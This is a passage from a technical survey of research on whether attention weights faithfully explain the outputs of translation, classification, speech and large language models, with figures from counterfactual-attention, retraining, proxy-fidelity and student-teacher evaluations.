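The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. The constraint keeps the predicted probabilities ŷ′ within ε of the original ŷ, where ε is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights with a JSD close to 0.69. In one hostile film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 (firmly negative) both times. Jain and Wallace conclude that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is misleading, because an equally good one highlights "was".

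Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when the model detected diabetes in a patient's records, presumably because a few words revealed the diagnosis. "Attention is not Explanation" also acknowledges that the model might never produce the alternative weights itself, and it leaves translation for later work.

### Whether the alternative weights count

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) makes two main objections. First, a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, don't come from any model. Second, finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false. A classifier that turns 179 weighted words into a single number will give nearly the same number for many sets of weights.

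They also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When they trained models with equal weights on every word, the balanced F-measure fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. It isn't surprising that changing attention has little effect on tasks where it contributes so little.

They then trained one model to imitate the original's predictions on a whole dataset while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. This was harder than finding different weights for each text separately, but on film reviews the imitator's weights reached a divergence of 0.615 from the original's with no loss of accuracy. They also fixed each model's weights in a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. This classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the imitator's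 weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter. The result does show that the original weights are useful to another model, but the imitator's weights could still accurately describe the imitator, whose encoder may have moved information about "waste" to the position of "was". *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that without knowing which explanations are plausible for a text, nobody can tell whether weights far from the originals are a false explanation or another valid one.

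Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that such models exist for some classification tasks, and that this should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the one faithful explanation. It is less clear how far the finding extends. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a failed attempt to train imitators with different weights for question answering and inference between sentences.

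### Equal weights in translation

Translation models depend on attention much more than text classifiers do. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) gave every input word the same attention weight, either in testing alone or in both training and testing. Their translation models were recurrent and worked on English and German.

| Task and score | Ordinary attention | Equal weights in testing only | Equal weights in training too |
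| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 90.7 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Inference between two sentences, accuracy | 75.7 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| Translating image descriptions, BLEU | 31.3 | 1.9 | 20.9 |
| Translating news commentary, BLEU | 12.6 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

They conclude that attention is a reasonable explanation where a model needs it, as in the last three rows. But the inference result is weaker evidence than it looks. In that model, the second sentence affects the classifier only through the weights on the first, so making the weights equal removes the second sentence's influence entirely, and accuracy drops to the level of guessing among three answers. This shows that the weights carry information, but not that the words with large weights are the reasons for the answer.

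The translation results show that the decoder depends on its attention weights, but not which output words depend on them, because a wrong word early in the sentence becomes part of the prefix and can cause errors in all the words after it.

### One word at a time

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided that problem by changing the weights for one output word at a time. They recorded whether the word changed, then restored the original weights before going on. Applied to the made-up weights for "book" in the running example, their three alterations would look like this:

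| German word | Original | Largest weight removed | Uniform | One permutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ich | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| habe | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| das | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Buch | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| gelesen | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| . | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The permutation always moves the largest weight to a different word. If the model still writes "book" under any of the three changes, the researchers call the changed weights a counterfactual attention, because they suggest a different source word but give the same output.

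They tested a German–English model on transcribed talks, and it produced 139,465 words and other tokens. About 68% were function words, counting the end-of-sentence token as a function word. They also tried four other changes to learn what the decoder needs from attention.

| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permuted | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
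| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| Kept under at least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the encoder's last state used | 20% | 2% |
| All weight on the top word | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% |

A little over half of the output stayed the same under at least one of the three main changes to the attention weights. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain a model's decisions, and note that a wider search could only increase the number of counterfactual weights found.

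The same table can support a more favourable conclusion for content words. Removing the largest weight changed 85% of them, and keeping only that weight preserved 83%, so in most cases the position with the largest weight was both needed and nearly enough. Attention in this model seems a fair guide to the source of a content word like "book", but a poor one for a function word like "the".

The words that stayed the same often look predictable from the English before them. The end-of-sentence token stayed the same in 94% of cases. Among content words, "bit" did so in 88%, "course" in 87% and "states" in 73%, and these are easy to guess after "a little", "of" and "united" respectively.

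### Counting the words that change

In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar turned the three alterations into a score. A word passes only if it changes under all of them:

$$F(M) = \frac{\text{output words that change under all three alterations}}{\text{all output words}}$$

A fully faithful model would score 1 on this measure. They also trained models to score higher. For German to English, these are the shares of words that changed:

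| Alteration | Content words, ordinary model | Content words, trained for the score | Function words, ordinary model | Function words, trained for the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest weight removed | 81% | 91% | 45% | 87% |
| Uniform | 90% | 98% | 48% | 100% |
| Permuted | 93% | 98% | 64% | 99% |
| All three | 76% | 89% | 32% | 86% |

The ordinary model's 32% for function words is the complement of the 68% from 2019. The two studies used the same kind of model and the same test data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. For Czech to English, training raised the score from 78% to 89% for content words and from 33% to 82% for function words.

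The permutation test is lenient because it shuffles the weights several times, and a word passes if any one shuffle changes it. Removing the largest weight is the most demanding of the three tests for both kinds of words.

All these figures come from a two-layer recurrent network with a single attention head. One set of weights determines what its decoder receives from the source at each step, so researchers know which weights to change. The original transformer has 48 sets of weights for every output word. If a researcher changed one set and the translation still contained "book", another head could have supplied the information. If the researcher changed all 48, the result wouldn't show which heatmap was faithful. Moradi (2020), in *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, gives this as the reason for starting with one head. Moradi and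 colleagues expect larger models to score worse because their decoders are better at predicting the next word from the prefix, but they didn't test this. Vashishth and colleagues permuted attention in a transformer, layer by layer, and its translations got much worse. This confirms that transformers need their attention as a whole, but it doesn't provide a score for individual words or heads.

### What an unchanged word means

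If "the" stays the same when the attention weights change, the English prefix may have been enough to predict it. In that case, the heatmap is misleading as an explanation of "the", but the attention mechanism hasn't failed. The weights may accurately describe what the decoder read from the German, even if the decoder didn't need that information to produce "the".

But if the prefix alone were enough for most function words, they should stay unchanged when all attention weights are set to zero. Only 9% did, and every one of them was a comma. Moradi and colleagues infer that function words need at least a basic representation of the source. So perhaps "the" needs some information about the German sentence but can get it from almost any position. Another possibility is that the decoder breaks down when it receives nothing from the source because it has always received something before.

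A translated word can also stay the same because of the encoder. In one example, the model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of its weight on "verfügbar", and it still wrote "accessible" when the researchers moved the weight to "alle" ("everyone"). The test can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The model may have predicted "accessible" from the prefix "we want to make this material" alone, or the encoder may have stored information about "verfügbar" at the position of "alle", which comes just before "verfügbar" in the sentence.

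The score also doesn't measure how much a word's probability changes. If the alteration lowers the probability of "book" from 0.95 to 0.40 and the next best word has 0.30, the word counts as unchanged, although the weights clearly mattered. But it counts as changed if its probability falls only from 0.41 to 0.39 and "novel" has 0.40. Li and colleagues' deletion method avoids this problem by recording the size of the drop.

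A changed word doesn't prove that the heatmap is right, either. The German–English system whose attention was off by one position has a heatmap that points to the wrong words, but it would probably pass all three tests because its decoder needed the positions with large weights. The tests measure whether the output depends on the weights and don't show what the encoder stored at each position.

### Training for the score

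To raise the score, Moradi and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y \mid x) + \log P(\hat{y} \mid x, \alpha')$$

Here ŷ is the word the model would normally produce, and α′ is the altered weights. The full version has one such term for each alteration. Suppose the model still gives "book" a probability of 0.50 after its attention weight on "Buch" is removed. The second term is then ln 0.50 = −0.69. If training lowers that probability to 0.10, the term falls to −2.30, which lowers the total loss. They capped the reward at 2.5, so pushing the probability below about 8% doesn't reduce the loss any further. Training this way from the start worked badly, so they first trained an ordinary model and then continued with the new loss.

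Average BLEU over three training runs rose from 24.9 to 25.2 for German to English and from 19.7 to 20.4 for Czech to English. The researchers think the new loss made the decoder rely more on the source and less on the prefix. In one example that supports this, the ordinary model translated the German for "hundreds of miles away in the north" as "hundreds of miles away from north america", and changing its attention made no difference. The retrained model wrote "away from north", which is clumsy but doesn't add "america".

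But the loss only rewards the model for changing its original word when the weights are altered, and doesn't require it to use the right source word. A network could satisfy the loss by learning to detect the alteration, for example by writing a different word whenever the weights are perfectly even. Training against uniform weights alone gives some sign of this. Every function word then changed under uniform weights, but only 60% changed when the largest weight was removed, up from 45%. Training against permuted weights carried over better, with 97% changing under uniform weights and 74% when the largest weight was removed, which is hard to explain by a trick specific to one alteration. So the retrained models probably do depend more on attention, but how much more is uncertain because the same three alterations were used for both training and testing. A fairer test would use an intervention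 that training never rewarded, such as deleting "Buch" from the input.

The higher score also provides no information about the original model. A new system that produces "the" in a different way does little to explain why an existing system produced it. For function words, a higher score isn't obviously an improvement. If English grammar determines that "the" comes next, it isn't a fault for a model to produce it without attention. Moradi and colleagues mention that the loss could exclude function words.

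They also trained a model to concentrate its attention on fewer words. For German to English, the average normalized entropy of its attention fell from 0.29 to 0.14, but its score stayed at 76% for content words and rose only from 32% to 33% for function words. The models trained for the score had slightly more spread-out attention than the ordinary ones.

### States the model never meets

Altered weights give the decoder a mixture of source vectors that it may never have received in training. This can have a large effect, even though the change is mild in one respect because the mixture is still an average of vectors the encoder produced. In the image-description results from Vashishth and colleagues, equal weights lowered BLEU by 29.4 points when they were imposed only after training, but by 10.4 points when the model had trained with them. Training with equal weights therefore removed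 roughly two-thirds of the drop.

The same concern applies to most experiments that change a network's internal states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple example how an intervention can produce an unnatural state. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius *r*, combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*). This state is 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the disc, although both coordinates come from natural states. The paper also reports that three common intervention methods move the states of real networks away from their usual range.

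They call such a shift harmless if it does not affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs never use. These pathways can even produce the behaviour the researcher expected. Whether a shift is harmless or pernicious also depends on the claim under test.

For attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the objection against evidence from unchanged predictions, arguing that weights a model would never compute are not a rival explanation of what it did. But the objection also weakens the evidence from changed words. If an odd mixture of vectors disrupts the decoder, "book" will change even if the original weight on "Buch" was not why the model produced it, and the model will look more faithful than it is. The 76% for content words may therefore be too high.

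Researchers can at least report how unusual their altered states are. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, does this in response to Grant and colleagues. Its intervention moved the state by 1.5% to 3.6% of its length at an early layer and by 5.3% to 14.3% at a late one, less than the normal variation between prompts. For translation, researchers could compare how far each alteration moves the attention average with how much that average normally varies from step to step. But a small shift doesn't guarantee that an intervention succeeded for the right reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions did, so there is nothing to check a detection method against.

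### Masking words and retraining

One way to avoid unfamiliar states is to retrain the model on the altered data. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted one such method, ROAR (remove and retrain), from computer vision. They mask the 10% of words with the highest attention weights in every text, train a new model on the masked texts, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained with 10% of words masked at random. If attention identifies the important words, accuracy should fall further than with random masking.

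Redundant words can hide the effect of masking an important word. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", which is enough to recognize a positive review. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the weights with the retrained model, mask another 10% of the words and retrain again, until every word is masked. They score attention by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for masking random words. A score of 0 means attention did no better than random, and 100% means accuracy fell immediately to the level it has when every word is masked.

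In tests using the same recurrent architecture as Jain and Wallace, and mostly the same datasets, attention scored 67% on diabetes records, 30% and 16% on two sets of film reviews, and 8% on anaemia records. On three artificial question-answering tasks, it scored between 67% and 78%. So there is no general answer to whether attention is faithful, even for one architecture. On most tasks, attention did about as well as the gradient methods tested, or better.

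Retraining replaces one problem with another, because the new model isn't the one whose weights somebody wanted to understand. Madsen and colleagues say that their method evaluates an architecture on a task, not a particular trained model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, adds that retraining doesn't directly assess the explanation of any single prediction. Both limitations matter to a translator who wants to know why a particular system wrote a particular word.

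Masking words can also reveal the correct label. If "bad" is rated important only in negative reviews, it is masked there but remains in a few positive ones, so a new model trained on the masked reviews can learn that "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy rise in one experiment as they masked more words. They argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is. The leak can still distort comparisons between methods. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), retraining tests can rank methods differently depending on whether they remove the most or the least important features first.

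Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since every step needs a new model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts it among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but notes that people have used it only at small scale. Translation would make the test harder. A classifier has one set of attention weights per text, whereas a translation model has one for every output word, so masking "Buch" to test its effect on "book" also removes it when the model produces "the".

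Later methods train only once. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the model on randomly masked inputs, so the masks carry no information from the explanations under test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and reports that masked texts were consistently in-distribution for the model only after such fine-tuning. If people then use the fine-tuned model, the test applies to the system that produces their predictions.

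The same idea would work for attention weights. Researchers could occasionally use uniform, permuted and truncated weights when training a translation model, without rewarding it for changing its output. Altered weights would then no longer be unusual inputs for the model, so if a translated word changed when the weights were altered, that would be better evidence that the model had relied on the original weights.

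## Scoring explanations against the model's own predictions

Researchers can also test an explanation without changing the attention weights, by using it to predict what the model will write. They score the prediction against the model's actual output, whether or not the translation is right, so nobody has to draw links by hand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed such a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*. Three of these researchers had helped introduce the deletion method the year before.

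### Words that AER can't score

One of their examples is a Chinese sentence about a crowded airfield and delayed flights. The English reference connects the two with "as a result of". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to this phrase, so it has no links in the gold alignment. Unlinked words like these make up 7.8%, 4.7% and 9.2% of the target words in their three test sets.

Och and Ney's formula counts any link for "result" as an error, whichever Chinese word it points to. Li, Liu and colleagues describe AER as skipping such words. Either way, a good explanation of "result" gets the same score as a bad one, although the model must have produced the word from something.

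### Predicting a word from two others

Suppose the prefix is "I read the" and the translation model's most probable next word is "book". An explanation method scores every German word and every prefix word for its relevance to "book". The researchers keep only the highest-scoring German word and the highest-scoring prefix word, and train a second model, the proxy, to predict the translation model's choice from those two words. A proxy should easily predict "book" from "Buch" and "read", but "habe" and "I" give it little information.

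They call the property they are measuring fidelity. For an explanation method, it is

$$\min_{Q}\,\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\log Q\big(f(c) \mid W_k(c);\, \theta\big)\Big]$$

Here *c* is the context (the source sentence and the prefix), *f*(*c*) is the word to which the translation model assigns the highest probability, and *W_k*(*c*) contains the *k* highest-scoring words from each side. *Q* is a proxy with parameters θ. Lower values are better.

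Nobody can compute this exactly, because it requires the best of all possible proxies and an average over all possible contexts. The team therefore trained three kinds of network as proxies, tested them on sentences held out from training, and reported the best result as perplexity. A perplexity of 5.5 means that the proxy's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as an even choice among five or six words.

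They also tried masking all the other words and having the translation model itself predict from the two that remained. For deletion on the smaller German–English task, this gave a perplexity of 54.3, compared with 5.5 for a trained proxy. When they resampled one test set, masking ranked the methods in the same order only 53% to 75% of the time, while the trained proxies did so at least 97% of the time. The translation model was never trained to predict from only two words, so its poor predictions are weak evidence of whether the explanation method chose the right ones.

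The team compared four methods. Deletion and attention are familiar from earlier sections. Weighted gradient is Ding and colleagues' saliency score, and gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient, ignoring its sign. These are the perplexities for transformers translating into English, with *k* = 1 and the proxy that the team used for most experiments:

| Source language | Sentence pairs | Deletion | Gradient norm | Attention | Weighted gradient |
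| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 167,000 | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| Chinese | 237,000 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
| French | 229,000 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 155.4 |
| German | 4.5 million | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| Chinese | 22 million | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| French | 40.8 million | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

(For the three large tasks, they trained the proxies on a sample of a million pairs.)

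The order is the same in all six rows. On the smaller German–English task, it also stayed the same when the proxy received more words and when the prefix came from the model's own translation instead of the reference. So force decoding doesn't seem to cause the order.

The order depends on which version of each method is tested. The team tested weighted gradient without averaging over noisy copies. That averaging more than halved the method's AER for Ding and colleagues, so the smoothed version might not come last. Attention's AER for German to English was 48.7, which is typical of a decoder-output alignment from a good layer.

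### Agreement with the ranking by AER

This experiment offers the most direct comparison of the two standards, because Li, Liu and colleagues also scored the four methods against human links on three test sets. The table gives AER in percent:

| Test set | Deletion | Gradient norm | Attention | Weighted gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese–English, smaller model | 50.6 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 79.2 |
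| Chinese–English, larger model | 32.7 | 49.3 | 42.1 | 79.2 |
| German–English, larger model | 34.1 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 73.5 |

AER and fidelity rank the four methods identically on the first and third test sets. On the second, attention and gradient norm swap ranks. The two measures therefore agree on 17 of the 18 pairwise comparisons (six pairs of methods on each of three test sets).

AER and fidelity agree on 17 of the 18 pairwise comparisons, but 15 of these follow from both measures ranking deletion first and weighted gradient last on every test set. The other three comparisons are between attention and gradient norm. AER agrees with fidelity on two of them, by margins of 2.1 and 0.6 points, and disagrees on the third, by 7.2 points. These results suggest that AER can identify the best and worst of the four methods, but can't settle the order of the two in between.

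The team expected some disagreement between the two measures, since fidelity is scored against the model's predictions and AER against human alignments. They also point out that the fidelity ranking was the same for every task, while the AER ranking was not. This consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out bias in the fidelity test.

### What the choice of words gives away

One possible bias is that deletion and the two gradient methods score words by their relevance to the word the model chose, whereas attention weights are the same whichever word comes next.

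Suppose that after "I" the model gives "read" a probability of 0.51 and "have" 0.49. Deletion will probably select "gelesen" to explain "read". If the probabilities were reversed, it would probably select "habe" to explain "have". In both cases the selected word gives the proxy a strong hint about the answer, although the model's two probabilities were almost equal. Attention has to select the same word in both cases. Part of deletion's lead over attention may therefore come from using the outcome as an input.

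*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) analyses this kind of leakage in classifiers. In its example, a patient's discharge notes support a 55% chance of returning to hospital and include the phrase "denies chest pain". A method that looks for words supporting readmission may leave out "denies", and the remaining words then suggest an 80% chance. But leakage can't fully explain the fidelity ranking, because weighted gradient has the same advantage as deletion and still comes last.

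Another problem is that the definition doesn't require the explanation method to look inside the model. Someone could run GIZA++ on the model's translations and select the source word it links to each output word. It would usually select "Buch" for "book", and a proxy would probably predict "book" well from that. Li, Liu and colleagues compare their selected words, when *k* is 1, to the word-level rules of older statistical translation systems.

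*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows the same problem with another score that relies on a separately trained model. The researchers selected ten words from each film review by how strongly each was associated with the predicted label. They used nothing from the classifier except its predictions, and the separately trained model still reached 83.7% accuracy.

So a good fidelity score shows that the selected words are enough to predict the output, but not that the model used them. The score may also favour regular patterns. On the smaller German–English task, deletion's selections gave 1.62 million distinct combinations of selected words and output, compared with 1.97 million for attention. The team suggests that deletion may have done better because its combinations were less varied. A proxy learns recurring patterns more easily, so an accurate explanation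 could score badly if the model relied on unusual combinations of words.

One remedy is to keep the proxy closer to the original model. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the most important parts of the input and retraining only the final layer of the classifier they want to explain. The other layers then process the input as before. The same method could be applied to a translation model, although its final layer might not make up for so much missing context.

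### Attention and saliency in speech models

Papi and colleagues compared attention with saliency maps instead of training a proxy. They made the maps with a method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SPES*. The method divides a spectrogram, which records the energy of the speech at each time and frequency, into small patches. It blanks about half of them at random and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change. It repeats this 20,000 times, then scores each patch by the average change over the runs in which that patch was blank.

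For the smallest model, Papi and colleagues needed about 27 hours to compute the maps for a test set of about three hours of speech, whereas transcribing the speech and extracting the attention weights took two and a half minutes. If the attention weights agreed closely with the maps, they would be a much faster substitute.

To compare each map with the attention weights, the researchers reduced it to one value per time step by keeping the highest value over all frequencies. They then computed the correlation between these values and the attention weights for three models, in English and Italian, on both transcription and translation. At the best setting for each, the correlation was between about 0.49 and 0.63. When they blanked the encoder's output vectors instead of parts of the recording, it was between 0.52 and 0.75.

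These figures are correlations, but the paper presents them as shares when it states that attention captures about 50% of input relevance and 52–75% of encoder saliency. Their squares, which give the share of variance explained, are lower, at 0.24 to 0.40 for the recording and 0.27 to 0.56 for the encoder vectors. The squares don't measure how much attention misses either, because errors in the saliency map also lower the correlation. If attention tracked the true relevance perfectly and the map had a correlation of 0.6 with it, attention and the map would also have a correlation of 0.6.

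The map also depends on how it is computed, much as an alignment depends on the extraction rule. When Papi and colleagues averaged over time and frequency on the development data instead of taking the maximum, the correlation for layer 5 of the smallest model fell from 0.57 to 0.46, even though the model and attention weights were the same.

The evidence cited for SPES's accuracy is a deletion test, which blanks the parts of the recording that the map ranks highest, a few percent at a time, and measures how much worse the transcription gets. Full maps score above 90 out of 100. But attention is compared with the reduced maps, and for the smallest model the fair comparison is between their score of 52.9 and attention's 41.2. Some of the drop from the full maps is expected, because the test on reduced maps removes whole slices of time instead of small patches. A score for removing slices at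 random would help show whether the gap between the reduced maps and attention is large.

The test also favours SPES, because SPES ranks patches by the effect of blanking them and the test scores that same effect. Fucci and colleagues have a good answer to the worry about unfamiliar inputs, because their models' training included blanked patches. That answer doesn't cover the encoder vectors, and Papi and colleagues blanked about 70% of those at a time.

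Attention might score quite differently against another saliency method. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) compared the 10% of words that each of seven methods ranked as most important in film reviews. A random selection would overlap with any of them by 10%. Most pairs of methods overlapped by between 11% and 30%, and the closest pair by 49%. Attention's overlap with the other six ranged from 15% to 30%.

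Nobody knows the model well enough to check an explanation against it. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this difficulty about human judges, and Cai and colleagues call it a paradox. Papi and colleagues accept that no gold reference is attainable, and call SPES a "silver reference". Their results give good reason not to treat attention and saliency as interchangeable, but are weaker evidence about which is wrong where they differ.

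### Timing words and deciding when to translate

Engineers still use attention in speech systems, often for purposes that don't require it to be faithful. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) found attention heads in the speech recognizer Whisper that locate words in a recording. Their method needs no extra training, and its timestamps were more accurate than those of earlier methods at tolerances of 20 to 100 milliseconds.

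A translation system can also use attention to time its output. *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (Tăsădan, Tomanová and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives speech in chunks of 320 milliseconds. It predicts the next word, feeds that word back into the decoder, and adds up the attention on the latest chunk. If the total is above a threshold, such as 0.2, the system waits for more speech. Otherwise it outputs the word.

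For French to English with an average delay under half a second, this method scored 24.0 BLEU, compared with 19.8 for an earlier rule based on attention. But for German to English with delays of 1.5 to 2 seconds, it scored 15.6, while waiting for a fixed number of chunks scored 16.6.

These are decoder-input weights, so they can't explain why the model chose the word. The system only needs the word's approximate position in the recording, and BLEU and the delay directly measure whether the rule works.

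### Giving a student the teacher's attributions

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, judge an explanation of one translation model by whether it helps another model translate. The first model, the teacher, is fully trained. For each sentence pair, an explanation method produces a grid of attribution scores showing how much each source word matters to each target word.

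The student is a new transformer trained on only 220,000 sentence pairs. It receives the source sentence and the grid, which it combines with its own attention scores before the softmax. The researchers tried adding the two, multiplying them, averaging them, and replacing the student's scores with the grid. They also tried using the grid in two places, the encoder's attention among source words and the decoder's cross-attention.

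The experiment covered eight methods. The table shows BLEU for six of them when the student multiplies the scores, the approach that generally worked best in the encoder. The teacher models come from Marian-MT, a family in which each model translates one language pair. Value zeroing replaces one word's value vector with zeros and measures how much another word's vector changes.

| Method | German, encoder | German, cross-attention | French, encoder | French, cross-attention |
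| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attributions | 25.8 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 25.6 | 55.8 | 19.9 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 | 54.1 | 26.3 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 31.7 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 26.1 | 37.9 | 27.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 21.8 | 33.5 | 25.2 |

In the encoder, every method helped, and attention and value zeroing added 20 to 29 points. In cross-attention, most combinations of method and operation made the translations worse. For Arabic to English, replacing the cross-attention scores lowered BLEU from 40.7 to about 14 with six of the eight methods.

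Gains of 20 points and more should raise suspicion, and the experiment's design may explain them. The researchers compute the grid from the reference translation and give it to the student in both training and testing. "Ich habe das Buch gelesen ." can be translated as "I read the book ." or "I have read the book .", but the grid has five columns for the first and six for the second. A student that can use this difference will match the reference more often, whether or not the scores describe how the teacher translates.

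Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the setting an oracle and treating the scores only as a way to compare methods. They also suggest that the encoder results may be so good because the encoder makes information about the whole future translation available at once.

The contrast with cross-attention supports that suggestion. A grid of source words for each target word ought to help most in cross-attention, where a translation model looks up source words, but each decoding step uses only the part of the grid for one target word. The researchers propose a different explanation for the poor results, that the grid stops matching once the student writes a word that isn't in the reference. They could separate the two explanations by force decoding the student, so that the grid always matches, and measuring how well the student predicts each word.

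As a check, they gave the student random grids and nearly diagonal ones, and BLEU fell by 2 to 4 points. This shows that not just any grid helps, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because neither kind of grid contains information about the wording of the reference.

### Whether helping a student shows faithfulness

In another experiment, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the target is now what the teacher does. For German to English, the student's BLEU against the teacher's output rose from 54.6 without attributions to 75.4 with attention. For French to English, it rose from 53.4 to 83.0 with value zeroing. But the grids were still computed from the translations that the student had to produce.

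Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues had designed a similar test in 2020 that avoids this leakage. Their student sees explanations during training but not during testing, so it benefits only if it learned something about the teacher from them that carries over to new inputs. They wanted to rule out, for example, an "explanation" that highlights the first word when the answer is 0 and the second when it is 1, which reveals the answer without explaining it. On text classification, attention and integrated gradients still helped students most under this stricter rule, so attention's good result in translation may not be due to leakage alone.

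*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a correction for tests that supply explanations. It separates the cases in which the explanation alone reveals the answer from those in which it doesn't, measures the explanations' benefit in each group, and averages the two. The choice of test design can change the conclusion. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a test that supplies explanations with one that uses them only in training. For some attribution explanations, the two tests' results correlated weakly or even negatively.

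To investigate why some grids help more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another small transformer, the Attributor, to predict the teacher's grid from the source sentence and its translation. Across the eight methods, the more often the Attributor identified the three most important source words, the more the grid helped the student (correlations of 0.88 to 0.97). The Attributor has no access to the teacher's internal states, so the most helpful grids are those a network can largely work out from the two sentences, as a word aligner does. A grid that accurately reflected some peculiarity of the teacher would be harder to predict and might help the student less.

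The results also conflict with the fidelity ranking. In Li, Liu and colleagues' test, gradient norm beat attention on all six tasks. With Marian-MT as the teacher, attention beat a nearly identical gradient-norm method by 12 BLEU points for German and 18 for French. Both tests use a model's behaviour in place of human links. The models and the ways of reading attention differ, so both results could be correct, but the tests can't be measuring the same kind of faithfulness to the model.

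### One mistranslation under each standard

The standards differ most when the model is wrong. Suppose again that a model translates "ich habe das Buch gelesen ." as "I bought the book .", and that "gelesen" has little influence on "bought".

An explanation that points to "gelesen" would still score well on AER. This scoring suits someone who wants to know which German word the system mistranslated, but not someone who wants to know why the system mistranslated it.

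Under the fidelity test, the best explanation is the set of source words from which a proxy can most easily predict "bought". Unlike AER, the test can score explanations of the mistake. But every explanation must include at least one source word, so none can show that the German hardly mattered.

A student with access to the grid would benefit most from any clue that the word was "bought" rather than "read". The clue would be just as useful if it came from an aligner that was given the finished translation.

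Of these tests, only blanking "gelesen" measures the word's effect in this model. If the probability of "bought" doesn't change, an explanation that gives "gelesen" a low score is right, regardless of the results from the annotators or the student. Even then, "habe" might have supplied the same information once "gelesen" was gone, so a researcher would also have to blank both words together.

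## Testing attention claims in large language models

Large language models can also translate, and researchers interpret their attention weights much as they interpret those of translation models. They use the weights to find the passage behind an answer, to label attention heads by the job they seem to do, and to align words. Testing these claims involves the same parts as a word alignment evaluation: a reference, a score, an extraction rule and sometimes an intervention, although large language models are built differently from translation models.

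### One sequence instead of two

Most large language models are decoder-only. They have no encoder and no cross-attention, so the German sentence is part of the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Translate into English: ich habe das Buch gelesen ." and the model has written "I read the". Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the instruction, the German words and the three English words. "Buch" can have the largest weight of any German word with only 0.10, while 0.80 of the head's weight lies outside the German sentence.

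Self-attention in a decoder-only model has an advantage over cross-attention, which covers only the German source: its weights put the German words and the English words generated so far on the same scale. A head could therefore show that "gentlemen" came from "ladies and".

A translation model's encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so the position of "das" can store information about "Buch". In a typical decoder-only model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so information about "Buch" can move forward to "gelesen" or the full stop, but not back to "das".

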